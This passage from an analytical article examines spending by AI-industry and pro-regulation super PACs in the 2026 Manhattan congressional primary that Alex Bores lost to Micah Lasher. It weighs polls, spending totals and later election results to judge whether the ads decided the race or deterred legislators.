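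Employees of AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign, in amounts limited by federal law. Anthropic's staff had given $186,000 by June 4, Google's $73,800 and Microsoft's $23,000. The super PACs spent far more than these sums, and more than Bores's own campaign did, according to a reposted article from The Verge.

### Bloomberg's money and the published totals

Bloomberg gave his $10 million to Stand For New York, a super PAC that he alone funded, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. RWDSU (2026), a retail workers' union that backed Bores, called the contribution "outrageous and shameful" and said that Bloomberg was the largest single donor in the race, which is probably true, at least among publicly named donors.

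Bores's supporters greatly outspent Think Big alone. But Think Big and Bloomberg's group together spent about $18 million to defeat Bores or elect his main rival, close to what outside groups spent for Bores.

News reports gave several totals for the race, mainly because they counted different groups. Sledge counted only the Leading the Future and Public First networks. Rogelberg included the other pro-Bores groups, and Gothamist counted all outside spending.

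| Published total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | AI-related groups: $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him |
| Over $39 million | Gothamist | All outside groups, including Bloomberg's |

The first two totals don't quite match. Adding Dream NYC, Larsen's group and Guardrails Alliance to Sledge's figure gives about $26 million, and the rest of the difference probably comes from Jobs and Democracy PAC. Sledge's total implies that the PAC spent about $13.1 million on Bores, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also gives roughly $13 million, but Transformer's tracker gives $15.03 million.

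Double counting may explain the gap. Citation Needed's list for June 15 to 17 has six digital purchases of $294,142 and five of $114,285. Counting each amount only once would remove $1.9 million, almost exactly the size of the gap. Groups sometimes file amended reports, and a tracker could count both the original and the amended version. The match could also be a coincidence, since several other amounts repeat in the same list and a group can buy identical blocks of advertising.

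The advertising tracker AdImpact ranked the race as the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. By Sledge's count, the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, 42% of it on Bores. Voters in the district cast 107,890 ballots, so AI-related groups spent about $250 per ballot by Rogelberg's total, or about $240 by the lower total.

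## Did the spending decide the primary or deter other politicians?

Lasher won the primary with 41,940 votes (38.9%), against 37,637 (34.9%) for Bores and 11,719 (10.9%) for Schlossberg. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead.

Lasher easily won the Upper West Side, which he represents in the Assembly and where Nadler had his base. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and won Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. He fell short on the Upper East Side, close to home, where Lasher won many precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. The overall margin was small enough that people could argue either that Bores lost because of the attack ads or that he came close to winning because of them.

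### Did the attacks help Bores?

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which favours AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". There is no published poll from before the group's involvement to confirm his starting figure. The earliest poll, taken from February 4 to 9, 2026, put Bores at 9%. By then, eleven weeks had passed since the network named him as its target, and both the RAISE Act ad and the Palantir ad had come out. He may well have been lower in November, when few voters outside his Assembly district would have known him, but Lasher had only 8% in the February poll.

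Several of the polls came from groups with a stake in the race. Leading the Future paid for a late February survey by Schoen Cooperman, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* describes a rival poll shared by Public First Action, whose numbers match those of a survey from the same week by Public Policy Polling (2026). City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2026) reported that Conway's campaign commissioned the poll in GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) surveyed the district for Grand Penn Community Alliance, a group interested in rebuilding Penn Station. It is unclear who paid for GQR's second poll, or for the pair that began with Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026).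 Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling*, an independent poll, came in May.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided or other | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 44% | ±5.7 |
| Schoen Cooperman | February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 47% | ±5.7 |
| GQR | February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 36% | ±4.4 |
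| GQR | May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20% | ±4.4 |
| Hart Research Associates | March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 35% | ±5.0 |
| Hart Research Associates | May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 32% | ±5.0 |
| Public Policy Polling | February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% | – |
| Honan | April 16–22 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% | ±5.6 |
| Tavern Research | May 11–15 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 38% | ±4.1 |
| Emerson College Polling | May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 37% | ±4.8 |

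Comparing polls by the same firm removes some of the differences in method. GQR's two polls fit Calvin's account best, since Bores rose 15 points in ten weeks, far more than chance would explain. But Lasher, whom no AI group was attacking, rose 12 points over the same period. Schlossberg was losing support and undecided voters were choosing candidates, which helped both men. Bores's three-point lead over Lasher in May was within the margin of error.

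Hart's two polls are evidence against a wave of sympathy for Bores, which should have widened his lead. Between the polls, Bores gained two points, which could be chance, while Lasher gained six and cut Bores's lead from five points to one.

The two firms also disagree about how much support Bores started with. Their late February polls had him at 11% and 20%, and each AI network released the figure that suited it. Later polls fit the higher number better. Apart from GQR's in May, every poll in the table from March onward had him between 19% and 21%. If he was already near 20% in February, his support barely changed during eleven weeks of advertising by both sides, which weakens both the claim that the attacks helped him and the claim that they made him lose.

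The attacks may still have helped Bores by making him better known, as he said at the time, according to West Side Spirit. In Hart's March poll he had 19% overall, but among voters familiar with all four main candidates he led Lasher 38% to 24%. Those voters were a small part of a sample of 404. They also probably follow politics more closely than most and may have preferred him for other reasons. Even so, the figures suggest that Bores had more to gain than his rivals from becoming known, even through a hostile ad.

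The attacks almost certainly brought Bores money. The Public First network launched to counter Leading the Future, as Sledge notes, and a second-term Assembly member would probably not have attracted $19 million in outside help otherwise. A backlash among ordinary voters is harder to establish. According to Rogelberg, a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

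### Did the advertisements beat him?

On election night, NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The margin was small enough that the ads could have decided the race by moving two voters in every hundred from Bores to Lasher.

Bores's weaker support among older voters also fits this explanation, because television and direct mail reach them best. A Siena College poll for AARP surveyed likely voters aged 50 and over from May 27 to June 1. Lasher had 32% and Bores 21%, with a margin of error of 5 points. But older voters were also the most likely to know and trust the people who had endorsed Lasher, who included Hochul, Bloomberg and Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992.

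Jewish Insider (2026) observed in May that these endorsements had not automatically brought Lasher wide support, and that other recent polls had given Bores a narrow edge. The endorsements may have mattered more in June, when undecided voters had to choose. Lasher also inherited the Upper West Side base that had helped Nadler win a similar contest in 2022 against Carolyn Maloney, who represented the East Side. Maloney endorsed Bores in 2026.

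Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Think Big, which makes it harder to credit Think Big's ads with the result. Attacks may work better per dollar than praise, but Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher explains the outcome at least as well as Think Big's $8 million.

The polls show no clear late shift either. Lasher led by two points in Emerson's mid-May survey and won by four. About half of Think Big's spending and most of the spending for Bores came between June 4 and the vote, yet the gap changed by less than the poll's margin of error.

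Nobody has published a measurement of the ads' effect, though a super PAC can test its mailers by withholding them from randomly chosen households and surveying both groups afterwards. Lasher's endorsements, his base and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain his four-point win. Think Big's ads may have added to his margin, and even a small effect could have mattered in a race this close.

### A winner who also wants AI regulation

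Bores lost the primary, but the winner, Lasher, held much the same position on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. When an interviewer asked Bores to name a policy they disagreed on, he couldn't. In his victory speech, which Rogelberg quotes, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Lasher won the general election in November.

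Bores would have entered Congress with a computer science degree and as the author of a state AI law, while Lasher campaigned mostly on housing, affordability and opposition to Trump. Leading the Future succeeded if it wanted to keep a specialist from drafting federal rules, but not if it wanted one fewer vote for regulation. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Public First Action had also failed, because it had hoped to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

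Vlasto said little afterwards. When Axios asked about Bores's loss, he said the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the loss. The network may also have found it embarrassing to celebrate because the winner was another of the bill's sponsors.

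Vlasto's crypto group, Fairshake, was much less modest in 2024. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, the group announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Such claims help a group that wants legislators to fear it, so Leading the Future's silence is hard to explain if its campaign was meant as a warning.

### Did other politicians take the warning?

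Bores told supporters in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example". Whether his defeat deters other politicians depends partly on what they noticed about the race. A cautious legislator could focus on the loss of a politician who wrote an AI law, while a more ambitious one could note that he received $19 million in help and came within four points of a seat in Congress. Kovacevich thinks Public First Action was countering Leading the Future's message by signaling that it would support politicians who lead a push for regulation.

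There is little evidence of what legislators have done in response. Axios points to Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, won on the same day that Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI policy. His win shows that a politician can defy the industry and still win, even in Trump's party. But he had taken his position months before the New York result. The pressure Axios describes came from the White House, and there is no sign that he faced a multimillion-dollar ad campaign.

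On June 4, while Think Big's ads were on the air, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium, co-sponsored by Bores, on new data centers. The ads evidently did not scare his colleagues away from every AI bill. But data centers draw complaints from neighbors, so voting to pause their construction probably takes less courage than voting to regulate AI models.

Bores has given evidence on both sides. Before the primary, he claimed that Democratic leaders were steering candidates away from AI, which would be deterrence if true. But by September he had told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the election, along with 16 members of Congress in a single week. All were Democrats. The 16 contacted him just after a resignation at Anthropic had drawn attention to AI safety, so their interest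 may have had little to do with his race. Talking to him privately also does not commit them to supporting a bill.

Deterrence is also hard to detect because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Someone could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced and co-sponsored before and after the campaign, ideally in both states where the network was active and states where it wasn't. Without such a comparison, most statements about the race's effect on politicians are commentary, including Axios's conclusion that "challenging the industry isn't proving politically toxic", which rested on a single day's primaries.

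Bores himself was not deterred. On September 15 he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million and aims to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the next presidential election. It plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there, and to help groups trusted by Democrats agree on what Bores calls "a shared floor of an agenda". He built a coalition of 55 organisations for the RAISE Act, and the new group applies the same method nationally. He told Gioino that Who Decides would not try to outspend Leading the Future, though he wished he had the money.

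### Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races while holding $34 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). It spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly in safe seats (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By Sledge's count, only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs went to contested general election races.

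Sledge suggests that the Manhattan primary may have forced the industry to keep a lower profile. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A simpler explanation is that Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, and a contested general election would pit it against one of them in the fight for control of Congress. In a safe seat, it can win a future member's goodwill at little cost and almost no risk. Both explanations are about the network's caution, and neither shows that legislators have become more or less willing to regulate AI.

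The candidate Leading the Future backed with the most money in a competitive general election lost. American Mission and another super PAC, the pro-data-center Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican House candidate who conceded to Democrat Sam Forstag.

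Think Big did better in Florida's 25th district, where it spent about $260,000 supporting Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting his challenger, Scott Singer, and Moskowitz won by five points. Kovacevich had said after the Manhattan primary that it was hard to see another battle like it coming. As in Manhattan, the two networks backed opposing candidates and the side that spent less won, though the Florida race was far smaller.

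These results are weak evidence of how well the ads worked. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost, but it was a good year for Democrats. South Carolina is more informative about deterrence, because Andrews used the industry's money as an argument against her opponent and won in a Republican state. Other candidates could copy her, at least where voters are angry about data centers. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

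Public First, a rival group, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White reports that the industry's super PACs have described their record more favourably, but finds that AI and crypto groups won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

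White's detailed example is Fairshake, whose spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future could produce a similarly high win rate, since it too put most of its general election money into safe seats. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear, and that defeats like Fairshake's have weakened it.
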